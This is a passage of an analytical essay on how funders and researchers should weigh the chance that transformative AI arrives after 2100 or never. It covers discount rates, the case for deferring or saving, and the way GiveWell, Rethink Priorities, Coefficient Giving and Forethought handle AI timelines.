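Suppose that programme A improves institutions and infrastructure that could last for centuries, while programme B, which costs the same, prepares society for AI. A yields 1 unit of good if transformative AI arrives by 2100 and 40 units if it arrives later or never. B yields 5 units in the first case and none in the second. If q is the probability of the second case, A's expected value is (1 − q) + 40q and B's is 5(1 − q). A is therefore better when 40q exceeds 4(1 − q), or when q is above 1/11 (about 9%).

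If the chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never is 19%, as in the first worked example, A is worth 8.4 units and B about 4.1. A planner who cuts the distribution off at 2100 would value A at 1 unit and B at 5, and would choose B even though it does about half as much good.

The break-even point also depends on how much of *q* is catastrophe. If catastrophe accounts for half of *q*, and A yields nothing after a catastrophe, A's average value in the late-or-never worlds falls from 40 units to 20. A is then the better choice only if *q* is above 1/6, or about 17%. The table repeats the calculation for other values of A.

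| A's value if AI hasn't arrived by 2100 and civilisation survives | Break-even *q* without catastrophe | Break-even *q* if half of it is catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 29% | 44% |
| 40 units | 9% | 17% |
| 100 units | 4% | 7% |
| 400 units | 1% | 2% |

Short timelines weaken the case for A in two ways, by lowering *q* and by raising the share of *q* that comes from catastrophe. Using Ord's estimate of catastrophe risk, an AI hazard of 1% a year gives a break-even of 10% and a *q* of 49%, so A wins easily. Raising the AI hazard to 5% a year increases the break-even to 15% and reduces *q* to 4%, so B wins.

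A planner who is unsure of *q* should use its probability-weighted average, because expected value is proportional to *q*. Someone who gives a 70% chance that the right figure is 2% and a 30% chance that it is 30% should use 10.4%. That is just high enough to make A the better choice, even though this person thinks the right figure is probably 2%.

### A constant yearly discount is a hidden truncation

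An analyst can avoid choosing a cut-off date by taking a fixed percentage off a programme's benefits for every year that passes, to allow for the chance that AI has arrived and made them worthless. A rate of 5% a year looks moderate. It implies a median arrival in 2040, within a year of the median in the mixture of easy, hard and impossible worlds. But the two forecasts then separate:

| End of year | No AI yet, at a constant 5% a year | No AI yet, in the mixture | Mixture's hazard in the following year |
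|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 49% | 47% | 4.2% |
| 2060 | 17% | 26% | 1.7% |
| 2100 | 2% | 19% | 0.4% |
| 2150 | 0.2% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 2200 | 0.01% | 13% | 0.3% |

A constant discount removes almost all of the late-or-never share by 2100, even if nobody decided to ignore it. For example, a flood barrier might do one unit of good a year for 200 years, or until transformative AI makes it redundant. With a constant discount of 5% a year, its expected total is 19 units, and less than half a unit comes after 2100. Under the mixture, the expected total is 44 units, and 19 of them come after 2100.

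Economists have faced the same problem with interest rates. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, asked how to value benefits centuries away when nobody knows what return capital will earn by then. He proposed averaging the discount factors (the present values of a future dollar) rather than the rates. Suppose the rate will be either 1% or 7%, with even odds. A dollar in 100 years is worth 37 cents now in the first case and about a tenth of a cent in the second, so its expected value is 18.5 cents. Discounting at the average rate of 4% would give 2 cents.

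In general, if the rate in scenario *j* is r_j, with probability p_j and discount factor a_j(t), the correct rate at time *t* is a weighted average:

R(t) = Σ w_j(t) × r_j, where w_j(t) = p_j a_j(t) / Σ p_i a_i(t)

Scenarios with high rates lose weight as *t* grows, because their discount factors shrink fastest, so R(t) falls towards the lowest possible rate. Weitzman also showed that, if each scenario's rate is constant, R(t) falls at a speed equal to the weighted variance of the rates, so it falls faster when the rates differ more.

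This applies to AI if the hazard replaces the interest rate and the chance that AI still hasn't arrived replaces the discount factor. The weights w_j are then the probabilities of easy, hard and impossible worlds, updated by Bayes' rule after *t* years without AI. The mixture's hazard therefore falls from its initial 6.1% towards zero, the hazard in impossible worlds.

The rate declines only if the uncertainty about it persists from year to year. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2014) explain in *Should Governments Use a Declining Discount Rate in Project Analysis?* that if each year's rate were an independent draw, the correct rate would stay constant. If the AI hazard were drawn afresh from the mixture every year, its average would stay at 6.1%, and the chance of no transformative AI by the end of 2100 would be about 1%. Some influences on AI, such as investment conditions, do vary like this.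 But the easy worlds differ from the others mainly in how hard transformative AI is to build, which doesn't change from year to year.

Arrow and colleagues also describe Freeman and Groom's argument that the discount rate should fall more slowly if experts are unbiased and forecast independently. In that case, much of the spread between their forecasts is error, which shrinks when an analyst combines the forecasts. AI forecasters rely on much the same evidence, so their errors are probably not independent, and combining their forecasts leaves much of the uncertainty in place.

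The choice of discounting method has large effects. Arrow and colleagues report that the estimated damage from emitting a ton of carbon is $10.70 at a constant 4% discount rate, but $19.50 under one model of uncertain interest rates. When they wrote, France discounted public projects at 4% a year for the first 30 years and 2% after that, and Britain also used a declining schedule.

Distant benefits lose weight in the early years, and a declining rate doesn't restore it. In the mixture, a benefit that depends on AI not having arrived by 2100 keeps only 19% of its value. Changing that date to 2150 or 2200 lowers the value only a little more.

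### When the share is too small to matter

Whether the late-or-never share is now too small to change a decision depends on the programmes being compared. For A to win, its advantage in late-or-never worlds must be more than (1 − *q*)/*q* times its disadvantage in the others, where *q* is the late-or-never share. That factor is 4 if *q* is 20%, 9 if it is 10%, 19 if it is 5% and 49 if it is 2%.

Long-lasting benefits can produce factors of this size. A programme that does steady good until AI arrives works for 9 years if AI arrives at the end of 2035, and for 174 years, about 19 times as long, if it arrives at the end of 2200. A programme whose benefits fade within a decade can't gain much from a late arrival.

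A small probability also justifies a small budget more often than no budget. Suppose that each doubling of spending on a group of timelines adds the same amount of good if one of those timelines occurs, and that this amount is equal for both groups. The best split then gives late-or-never worlds a fraction *q* of the budget, so a foundation with a *q* of 5% would spend 5% of its money on them. One person can't split a career that finely, but a community can divide its members between the two groups in that proportion.

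### More good per dollar if AI comes early

Another objection concerns leverage, which is how much good a given effort does if a particular timeline is correct. Ord's essay for Forethought gives one reason to expect more leverage if AI arrives early, which is that few people work on AI safety and governance now, so each additional person matters more than they will later. Ord thinks this sometimes outweighs the risk that work will produce results too late. An early arrival is also easier to plan for, because the world would still be much like today's.

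High leverage can reverse the choice between A and B. If B did 10 units of good instead of 5, the break-even *q* would rise from 9% to 18%, and if B did 25 units it would be 37.5%. But the expected-value rule already accounts for leverage in the value of each programme in each timeline. A planner who gives early timelines extra weight for leverage and then drops the late ones counts leverage twice.

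Leverage also differs between kinds of work. Preparing for AI does the most good if AI arrives soon, while a flood barrier or a well-designed constitution does the most good if it doesn't. So if AI safety work has high leverage in early timelines, that is a reason to fund it, but it doesn't show how much good other programmes would do in late ones.

Even within AI work, slow projects can lose only a modest share of their expected value. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years from planning to real influence, and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best option about half the time once they take AI timelines into account. He thinks the world at large does too little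 to prepare for early arrival, but people who already specialise in the AI transition may do too little work that is slow to produce results.

### Waiting until AI has failed to arrive

The strongest objection is that work aimed at scenarios where transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never can wait. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2040, people can turn to that work then, and if it has, they will have avoided wasting money on it. So someone can accept a 19% chance of those scenarios, agree that A is worth twice as much as B, and still reasonably put B first.

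Suppose a foundation can afford one programme now and the other at the end of 2040. The mixture gives a 53% probability that AI arrives by the end of 2040, a 28% probability that it arrives between then and the end of 2100, and a 19% probability that it arrives later or never. Let *d* be the fraction of A's 40 units that remains after the delay.

| Plan | AI by 2040 | AI from 2041 to 2100 | AI after 2100 or never | Expected value |
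|---|---|---|---|---|
| A now, B in 2040 | 1 | 6 | 40 | 9.8 |
| B now, A in 2040 | 5 | 6 | 40 × d | 4.3 + 7.6 × d |

If A loses nothing by waiting, starting with B is worth 11.9 units, compared with 9.8 for starting with A. Starting with B remains better as long as *d* is above 72%, so A should go first only if it loses more than about 2% of its late-world value for each year of delay.

Delay is less dangerous for late arrival than for early arrival. Ord warns that people can't wait for the uncertainty about early AI to resolve, because it probably won't resolve until the events have begun. But if transformative AI arrives late, people will have the years before 2040 as warning. The argument for deferral therefore holds for many programmes and fails only for those that lose value quickly.

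Some programmes lose value when they start later because their benefits compound. If benefits grow 3% a year, starting 14 years later leaves only 66% of the benefit at any later date, below the 72% threshold. Movements and organisations can grow much faster than that for a time. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income. It had more than 10,000 members 17 years later. Had they waited 14 years to launch it, it would have had only three years to grow by then.

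But compounding rarely lasts for centuries. Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford University's Global Priorities Institute, made this point in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview about when to give. If a school's effects grew faster than the interest rate indefinitely, they would eventually outgrow the economy. In practice, pupils who earn more spend most of the extra income, so the boost ends up growing only as fast as the economy.

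Irreversible losses are a clearer case for acting now. Weitzman lists biodiversity loss and radioactive waste disposal among problems whose effects last for centuries. Nobody can save a species in 2040 if it died out in 2035. A permanent repository for radioactive waste might be able to wait, since the waste could stay in temporary storage for another 14 years if the storage is safe. If an opportunity has a 5% chance of disappearing each year, only 49% of its expected value is left after 14 years.

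The decades it takes to build some fields can also be a reason to start now, because more money later can't make up for lost time. In the interview, Wiblin compares such work to a building whose top floor has to wait for the lower ones. If a research field needs 30 years to mature and people will need its results by 2060, work has to begin by 2030. If they won't need the results until 2110, starting in 2040 leaves plenty of time, unless the work requires several such stages in sequence. Some fields grow faster. Ord recalls that AI governance was only a proposal when he met its founder, Allan Dafoe, about ten years before he wrote, and it now has hundreds of practitioners.

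Trammell replies to Wiblin that much of this dependence on sequence amounts to diminishing returns within each year. If so, it is better to spend a little every year than to spend everything at the start or the end. A few researchers can keep a slow field going at low cost while most of the money goes to urgent work.

Deferral can also fail because funders may never see a clear time to stop waiting. In the mixture, the late-or-never share reaches 50% only after 20 years without AI, in 2046, and 80% only in 2068. A funder who waits for 80% confidence would wait through more than half of the time left until 2100. A funder who assumes a constant hazard would never stop waiting, because the chance of AI arriving in any coming year would stay the same however long it had failed to arrive. People who defer late-world work should therefore decide in advance what date or evidence will make them start.

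### Saving to give later

Saving defers spending while the money grows. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) concludes that, under standard assumptions, patient philanthropists, who care as much about people in 2200 as about people now, should invest most of their resources in most circumstances.

The argument starts from the fact that other people prefer a benefit now to the same benefit later, so they demand interest before they will lend or invest. If a safe investment pays 6% a year, and the cost of doing a given amount of good rises 4% a year because people are getting richer, a donor who waits a year can do about 2% more good, and the gain compounds. The American stock market has returned more than 7% a year after inflation over the past century, which doubles money roughly every decade.

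Trammell illustrates the effect with land. A hundred-year lease costs about 90% of the price of owning the land, so someone who buys the land and immediately sells such a lease gets control of it from year 100 onwards for about a tenth of its price. Trammell adds that later donors will know more about what works, and that now is unlikely to be the best time to give.

Other people's giving can strengthen the case against cutting the distribution off. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studies funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest versions of the model, the more patient funders spend nothing early on and the less patient ones spend nothing later.

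In the interview, Trammell agrees that if transformative AI is coming soon, donors have an important and fleeting opportunity that they shouldn't miss. If it is more than about a decade away, he thinks it's unclear whether they should spend or save. AI might solve the problems that the savings were for, or it might raise the return on investments and help institutions keep to their founders' intentions for centuries.

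The mixture shows how the case for saving changes over time. Assume that saved money becomes worthless if AI arrives, and call the interest rate minus the yearly rise in the cost of doing good the donor's net return. To justify saving until the end of a period, the net return must make up for the chance that AI arrives first:

| Period of saving | Chance that AI doesn't arrive during it | Net return needed to break even |
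|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 to end of 2040 | 47% | 5.5% a year |
| End of 2040 to end of 2100, if no AI by 2040 | 40% | 1.5% a year |
| End of 2026 to end of 2100 | 19% | 2.3% a year |
| End of 2026 to end of 2100, at a constant 5% hazard | 2% | 5.3% a year |

The 2% net return in the earlier illustration isn't quite enough to justify saving from now until 2100, and is far too low to justify saving only until 2040. But if AI hasn't arrived by 2040, the same 2% is enough to justify saving from then on. A constant discount misses this change because it requires the same high return in every period. Savings can also be lost. Wiblin and colleagues discuss Islamic charitable trusts that came to own large parts of the economies of Egypt, Persia and the Ottoman Empire, but expropriation or the First World War eventually ended them. A 1% yearly chance of losing the fund would add about one percentage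 point to each required return in the table.

A few donors already save this way. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* has about $3.2 million invested for opportunities that may be years, decades or centuries away. It makes one grant a year, worth less than 1% of the fund, to keep its grantmakers in practice. In September 2025 it gave $5,393 to METR, partly for research on how quickly AI's time horizon is growing. This research could help a patient fund decide when to spend its money.

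### Arrival in 2150 and no arrival at all

Cutting the distribution off at 2100 removes both late arrival and "never", which call for different work. If transformative AI arrives in 2150, people will need solutions that last until then, but can leave some of the hardest problems to AI. They will also need to manage its arrival. By then, safety techniques designed for today's models and agreements among today's companies will probably be out of date, but sound institutions and basic research on how to control AI might still help. Ord similarly advises people who take long timelines seriously to put less effort into plans that depend on the details of today's world.

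If AI never arrives and civilisation survives, people will have to solve every problem themselves and temporary solutions will eventually run out, so durable ones become much more valuable. For example, a temporary sea wall might do 1 unit of good a year until 2150, while a durable one that costs the same protects fewer people and does half a unit a year for 1,000 years. If AI arrives in 2150 and takes over protecting the coast, the temporary wall will have done 124 units of good and the durable one 62. If AI never arrives, the totals are 124 and 500. If these are the only two possibilities, the durable wall is the better choice when the chance of "never" is above about 14%.

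In the mixture, worlds where transformative AI is impossible make up 26% of the cases where it has not arrived by the end of 2100, 32% by the end of 2150 and 73% by the end of 2500. So the further ahead people plan, the more they should plan as if it will never arrive. Weitzman similarly concludes that the best policy for very long projects leans towards what would be best if interest rates turn out low.

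The reason transformative AI might never arrive also matters. If it is impossible, nobody has to prevent it. If a permanent ban stops it, people must pay for inspections and keep governments committed for as long as the ban lasts, and work that makes the ban stable has value throughout.

### When the shortcut is safe

Ignoring the late-or-never share saves effort, and it won't change the decision if at least one of these conditions holds:

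- The same programme is better whether or not AI arrives by 2100. Two charities that distribute the same mosquito nets in neighbouring regions, for example, will usually rank the same way in both cases.
- The programmes being compared deliver all their benefits within a few years, so that nothing after 2100 affects them.
- The possible gain in late-or-never worlds is too small. If *q* is at most 20%, a programme that is worse in the other worlds needs an advantage there of more than four times its disadvantage.
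- The late-world work loses little by waiting, and someone has committed to a date or a signal for starting it.
- The donor is small, and other funders already give late worlds as much as they deserve.

The last condition rarely helps a government or a large foundation, because its own budget largely determines how much late worlds receive.

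## How funders and researchers treat late arrival now

A grantmaker's plan implies a forecast about transformative AI even if the grantmaker never makes one. *Preparing Effective Altruism for an AI-Transformed World* describes a movement divided between people who work on AI safety because they expect transformative AI and people in other causes who implicitly act as if it isn't coming. The second group in effect puts the chance that it arrives after 2100 or never at 100%, while people who plan only for the next few years of AI in effect put it at zero. Several funders and researchers now work between these extremes, though few state how much weight they give to late arrival.

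### One discount for every fund

Rethink Priorities (2026), a research organisation, launched its Cross-Cause Fund in May. The fund pools donations and divides them among eight other funds, which cover global health, animal welfare, nuclear weapons, biosecurity and AI safety. The researchers estimate how much good a dollar given to each of the eight does in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away. They then score the funds under several worldviews, which are combinations of moral and factual beliefs. They allocate an assumed budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, using nine methods of combining the worldviews.

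The adjustment for AI is much simpler. If a worldview includes an X% chance of a near-term AI catastrophe, the model takes X% off the score of every fund that doesn't work on AI risk, because AI might reduce the impact of those funds' work. A member of the team chose the default of 40% after informally asking several people who work on AI or cause prioritization, including some at AI laboratories. The team member called it an approximation without a rigorous model behind it, and hoped to improve it with surveys or an expert panel.

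Raising the discount from 40% to 90% hardly changes what animal welfare receives and gives AI safety only a little more. This is probably partly because the discount lowers the score of every fund except the AI fund by the same percentage, so the other seven keep their order. The increase divides their scores by six relative to the AI fund. Under a worldview in which animals matter a great deal, an animal welfare fund might score 20 times as high as the AI fund before any discount, 12 times as high with a 40% discount, and still twice as high with a 90% discount.

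The higher discount also reduces the total for global catastrophic risks. The team member attributed this to the discount's effect on biosecurity and nuclear work, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same discount applies to animal welfare. The team member saw reasons to treat biosecurity differently in future versions. AI could cause a catastrophe by helping someone make a pathogen, so stockpiles of protective equipment might become more useful as AI improves.

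This calculation does not give a separate figure for the chance that transformative AI arrives late or never. The 60% left after the discount combines that chance with the chance that AI arrives soon without harming the fund's work. The discount is also the same for every period, although the model already sorts benefits by period. The table shows how the discount could vary by period, using the mixture of easy, hard and impossible worlds from the first worked example.

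| When the benefit occurs | Flat discount | Discount if AI's arrival ends the benefit | Discount if AI's arrival halves the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years from now | 40% | 14% | 7% |
| 5–10 years | 40% | 35% | 18% |
| 10–20 years | 40% | 54% | 27% |
| 20–100 years | 40% | 78% | 39% |
| 100–500 years | 40% | 90% | 45% |
| More than 500 years | 40% | 93–95% | about 47% |

If AI's arrival would end the benefit, a flat 40% discount is too high for the next decade and too low after that. Suppose two funds have equal scores before discounting, but one does all its good within five years and the other does it 20 to 100 years from now. A flat discount of any size leaves them equal. With the discounts in the third column, the first fund scores nearly four times as high as the second.

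The team member thought this kind of change could matter more than the exact percentage. It would mean asking separately, for each cause, how likely AI is to disrupt the work by a given date and how much of the benefit would survive.

### GiveWell's 1.4 points

GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, allows for disruption through a yearly discount on future income gains. GiveWell (2020) set the rate at 4%. Of this, 1.7 points account for people being richer later and gaining less from extra income, and 0.9 points cover compounding benefits that the model otherwise misses, such as better nutrition. The remaining 1.4 points are for "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that some event or long-term change will prevent the expected benefits. This includes catastrophes, political instability and major changes in economic structure. The figure was one researcher's judgement. A colleague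 preferred a total rate of 6% but considered 4% reasonable.

*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (Oscar Delaney, writing as OscarD, 2022) objected that 1.4% a year is too low for anyone who takes AI forecasts seriously. Cotra had just given transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving within 18 years, which implies a constant yearly chance of 1 − 2^(−1/18), or 3.8%. The median forecast in the 2022 AI Impacts survey was 37 years away, which implies 1.9%. Delaney then raised GiveWell's total rate to roughly match each forecast, leaving some room for other kinds of disruption.

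| Basis | Yearly chance of disruption | Chance of no disruption by the end of 2100 | Total discount rate | Fall in the value of deworming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell | 1.4% | 35% | 4% | |
| AI Impacts survey | 1.9% | 25% | 5% | 19% |
| Cotra's 2022 forecast | 3.8% | 6% | 7% | 45–46% |

Deworming is sensitive to the rate because treated children earn more only once they grow up. In the third column, which counts from the end of 2026, GiveWell's rate leaves a substantial chance of late arrival, although nobody chose it for that purpose, while the rate based on Cotra's forecast leaves almost none. Delaney recognised that a constant rate was crude and suggested tracking the chance of disruption year by year.

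In a rough calculation, replacing the 1.4 points with the chances in the mixture, and keeping the other 2.6 points, cuts the value of deworming by about half, which is close to the effect of Delaney's 7%. The calculation assumes that a treated child earns a fixed extra amount each year from 10 to 50 years after treatment, and that AI's arrival ends the gain. About two thirds of the remaining value comes from hard and impossible worlds, so dropping those worlds would make deworming look far worse than it does under the mixture.

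A commenter replying to Delaney pointed out that transformative AI might take years to affect the poorest countries, so its arrival date would be too early a cut-off. AI could also make a saved life more valuable, if the person then lived longer or better. For life-saving charities, the commenter would discount only for the chance of extinction or a global catastrophe. A single discount rate for AI can't be right for both saving lives and raising incomes, since extra income probably matters less in a world that AI has made rich.

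GiveWell later commissioned Rethink Priorities' *A review of GiveWell's discount rate*, which tentatively advised keeping the 1.4 points. Rethink Priorities suggested a total discount rate of 4.3% because it estimated higher economic growth. It also found that organisations linked to effective altruism put existential risk at 0.1% to 2.3% a year. The highest figure matches the one in a review by SoGive, a charity analysis group, which recommended a total rate of 4.8%, which would lower the value of deworming by about 15%.

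The 4% rate was still under debate in January 2026, when *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) summarised three evaluations of the 2023 review. One criticism was that GiveWell applies its rate to percentage gains in income. Because incomes are growing, a 4% rate on percentage gains is equivalent to a rate of more than 7% on gains in money. A grantmaker who added several percentage points to the rate for AI without noticing this would discount later income more steeply than intended.

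The choice of rate now affects fewer of GiveWell's grants. GiveWell (2025) no longer considers deworming a high priority and intends to reduce its support over time, for reasons unrelated to AI. Deworming grants take a lot of staff time, and continued treatment may achieve less where infections have already fallen. In Kenya, intestinal worm prevalence fell from about 32% to 6% in roughly a decade. For its top charities, which mostly save lives, GiveWell has said that even a 10% rate would probably not change its overall recommendations.

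### Spending faster or saving for later

Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, has let AI forecasts influence how fast it spends on health. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised the commitment from $175 million seven months earlier. The grantmaker did this mainly because it expects much more money for global health in the coming years, so it wants to fill gaps now and help charities grow. Transformative AI was a secondary reason. If AI makes the world much richer, people will need less aid later, so a fixed sum does more good if donors spend it before then.

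This reasoning has a drawback if transformative AI arrives late or never, because the need for aid continues and the fund has less money left to meet it. The shortfall is probably modest, because Coefficient Giving describes the billion dollars as a one-off surge and expects other donors to follow. But it also warns that those donors' money may not materialise. If AI companies' share prices fell during a long delay in AI, donors could be short of money while aid was still needed.

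Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, open until August, acknowledged that the vast majority of the funder's work on health, science and growth isn't focused on the possibility of transformative AI, and offered $10–30 million for projects that are. That is 1% to 3% of the 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations. The request describes several futures, including one in which AI compresses decades of medical research into a few years and another in which it takes away the export jobs that poor countries rely on to develop. Coefficient Giving expects to make separate bets on different outcomes and invites research on how cost-effectiveness estimates should change. Both the bets and the research would make its assumptions about AI easier to see, but all the scenarios in the request involve AI having large effects.

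According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, Will MacAskill has suggested that a large donor might give only 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029 and keep the rest for a period when AI rapidly accelerates its own development. Manifund recommends giving 30–50%, partly because it expects other philanthropic money to grow faster than investments in AI. If that acceleration is late or never comes, a donor who follows MacAskill's suggestion still has 95% of the money, but it helps nobody until the donor sets another condition for releasing it.

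### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares leverage across three dates by which AI could fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, of 2035 and of 2045. It also separates two kinds of work:

value of preventing takeover = reduction in takeover risk × value of the future if AI doesn't take over

value of improving the trajectory = improvement in that future × chance that AI doesn't take over

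Work to prevent AI takeover probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in 2 to 10 years. Experienced researchers who can start immediately have the most leverage near the start of that range, when few people are working on the problem. Funders have more leverage near the end of it, because a new field can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two. Work on the trajectory, such as preventing AI-assisted coups, probably has the most leverage if AI arrives in more than 10 years, because society then has a better chance of avoiding takeover.

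Two of Forethought's researchers also estimated the value of a future without takeover by multiplying the chances of avoiding several other failures. Both gave the highest value to arrival in 2035. Their figures for 2035 were 29% and 54% higher than for 2027, mainly because a sudden transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They were 93% and 58% higher than for 2045, mainly because the researchers expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by then, but the inputs behind the 93% multiply out to 75%. The researchers put little trust in these numbers and said that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have favoured 2027.

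The study includes no scenario in which transformative AI arrives after 2045 or never arrives, although those outcomes have a 39% probability in the mixture. Its two formulas can easily be extended to the "never" case. If transformative AI never arrived, work to prevent AI takeover would achieve nothing directly, and work on the trajectory would keep only the benefits that don't depend on AI, such as stronger democratic institutions.

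Arrival in 2120 is harder to add to the study's analysis. The study argues for leverage in later timelines partly on the grounds that the effective altruism community has grown by 10–25% a year. Growth of 10% a year would make the community a plausible six times or so as large by 2045, but an implausible 8,000 times or nearly so by 2120. An analysis of late arrival would therefore need its own estimates of who will be working on AI by then and what they could inherit from people working now.

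### A portfolio with slow projects

In an essay for Forethought, Ord gives funders, career advisers and movement builders a reason to include slow projects even if their median date for transformative AI is early. His examples include founding a research field, completing a PhD, rising through a government department and writing a book. Ord hesitated to write *The Precipice* because he thought AGI might be too close, and later decided there was no time for another book. He now thinks he gave that argument too much weight, since on his forecast the five years a book takes reduce its expected value by only a fifth.

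The loss grows quickly for people with shorter timelines. One person who replied to Ord gives a 50% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within five years. If that would make the book useless, its expected value halves, and it must be twice as good as a project with immediate results to be worth writing. On Ord's forecast, it need only be 25% better. Ord notes that a person's best option is often several times better than the next best, so many slow projects could be worth doing on either forecast.

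The same reply argued that work aimed at early arrival remains useful if AI arrives later, while work aimed at late arrival does little good if AI comes soon. The case for this is good when "late" means 2040. Forethought similarly argues that people who study today's AI systems form a research community that can move on to other problems, but it adds that delaying some work for longer timelines has drawbacks.

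The argument is much weaker if transformative AI arrives after 2100. Today's researchers will have retired by then, and the work most likely to still be useful, basic research and sound institutions, comes from the slow projects on Ord's list. If transformative AI never arrives, most of the work on controlling it will have no use. The argument therefore supports focusing most AI safety work on early timelines, but it doesn't justify relying on whatever carries over from that work to prepare for later ones.

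### Does AI undercut other causes?

In 2025 researchers at the organisation behind the Cross-Cause Fund examined three arguments for giving up work on causes other than AI. One is that well-behaved superintelligent AI will solve the other problems. They replied that many problems need political or cultural change as well as inventions. Effective HIV drugs exist, for example, but people still die when governments stop paying to distribute them. Companies that profit from factory farming will also have AI to help them. Another argument is that misaligned AI will kill everyone, so nothing else matters. The researchers replied that someone who gives this a 10% chance should still care about the other 90% of cases.

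The third argument is that AI will change the world so much that it makes all current plans obsolete. The researchers replied that this argument would also undermine much current work on AI, and that a cause loses its experts if work on it stops. They also noted that Bertrand Russell predicted in 1951 that the century would end in human extinction, a return to barbarism or a world government. People who kept working on ordinary problems after 1951 were right to do so.

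Critics said the researchers had chosen a claim that was too easy to refute. They argued that AI could reduce the value of other work by 50–90% without eliminating it, which would justify moving a lot of money. AI safety might also be more valuable than other causes even if AI doesn't affect them. The researchers accepted that milder versions of the argument deserve attention, but rejected a standard discount for all causes because AI can also make some work more valuable. For example, if AI makes biological weapons easier to design, restricting access to the ingredients becomes more important. This is also a good objection to the flat 40% discount that their own organisation adopted a year later.

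Conrad (2026), who funds alternatives to meat, argues in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* that grantmakers in fields like this one should plan more for transformative AI. Conrad thinks they mostly ignore a 25–60% chance that it arrives within five years, and compares this to 2024, when many global health and climate funders failed to prepare for a Trump victory that had about a 50% chance, and then lost American aid and climate programmes. If AI soon makes cultivated meat cheap to develop, regulation could become the main obstacle, so regulatory work looks more valuable now. Conrad also expects most fields to have neglected projects outside their current strategies. If transformative AI arrives soon, the best of these might do 10 to 100 times as much good as a grant that only just meets the funder's usual standard.

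The calculation supports Conrad's position even on cautious assumptions. If there is a 25% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, a grant that is useful only in that case is better than an ordinary grant if it would then do more than four times as much good. If the chance is 60%, it needs to do only 1.7 times as much. This supports funding the best such grants, which may be few, without changing most of a portfolio. On Conrad's figures, there is a 40–75% chance that transformative AI takes longer than five years.

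The two positions are therefore closer than their titles suggest. The 2025 argument shows that other causes keep much of their value, and Conrad's shows that the best grants within those causes may have changed. One commenter on Conrad's post recommended projects that remain valuable whether AI comes soon or much later. That is sensible where such projects exist, but requiring every grant to do well in both cases would exclude the best grants for each. A funder can get the same protection by making some grants suited to early arrival and others suited to late arrival.

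### Keeping the share visible

A funder can account for the chance that transformative AI arrives late by using a range of discount rates rather than a single one. Delaney proposed this in a companion post, *GiveWell misuses discount rates*. Distant benefits then keep more of their value than they would at the average rate, as in Weitzman's argument about interest rates. Rethink Priorities considered the point valid but outside the scope of its review.

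Funders can also publish an allocation calculated with no AI discount beside the one they recommend, to show how much of the recommendation depends on AI arriving soon. Donors to the Cross-Cause Fund can already change the model's assumptions in an online tool, and Rethink Priorities publishes its default inputs.

The most direct method is to estimate each grant's value separately for cases where transformative AI arrives early, later this century, after 2100 or never. The probabilities below come from the mixture, and the values are invented.

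| Outcome | Probability | Mosquito nets | Faster approval of new medicines | Long-lasting water system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI by the end of 2035 | 40% | 10 | 25 | 3 |
| AI from 2036 to 2100 | 41% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| AI after 2100 | 14% | 10 | 8 | 40 |
| AI never | 5% | 10 | 8 | 60 |
| Expected value | | 10 | 17.7 | 13.9 |

The nets wear out after about three years, so their value barely depends on AI. The medicines grant is best overall because AI might soon produce many new drugs. The water system comes second, but more than 60% of its expected value is in the two bottom rows. Without those rows, and with the other probabilities rescaled, its value falls to 6.5, below that of the nets.
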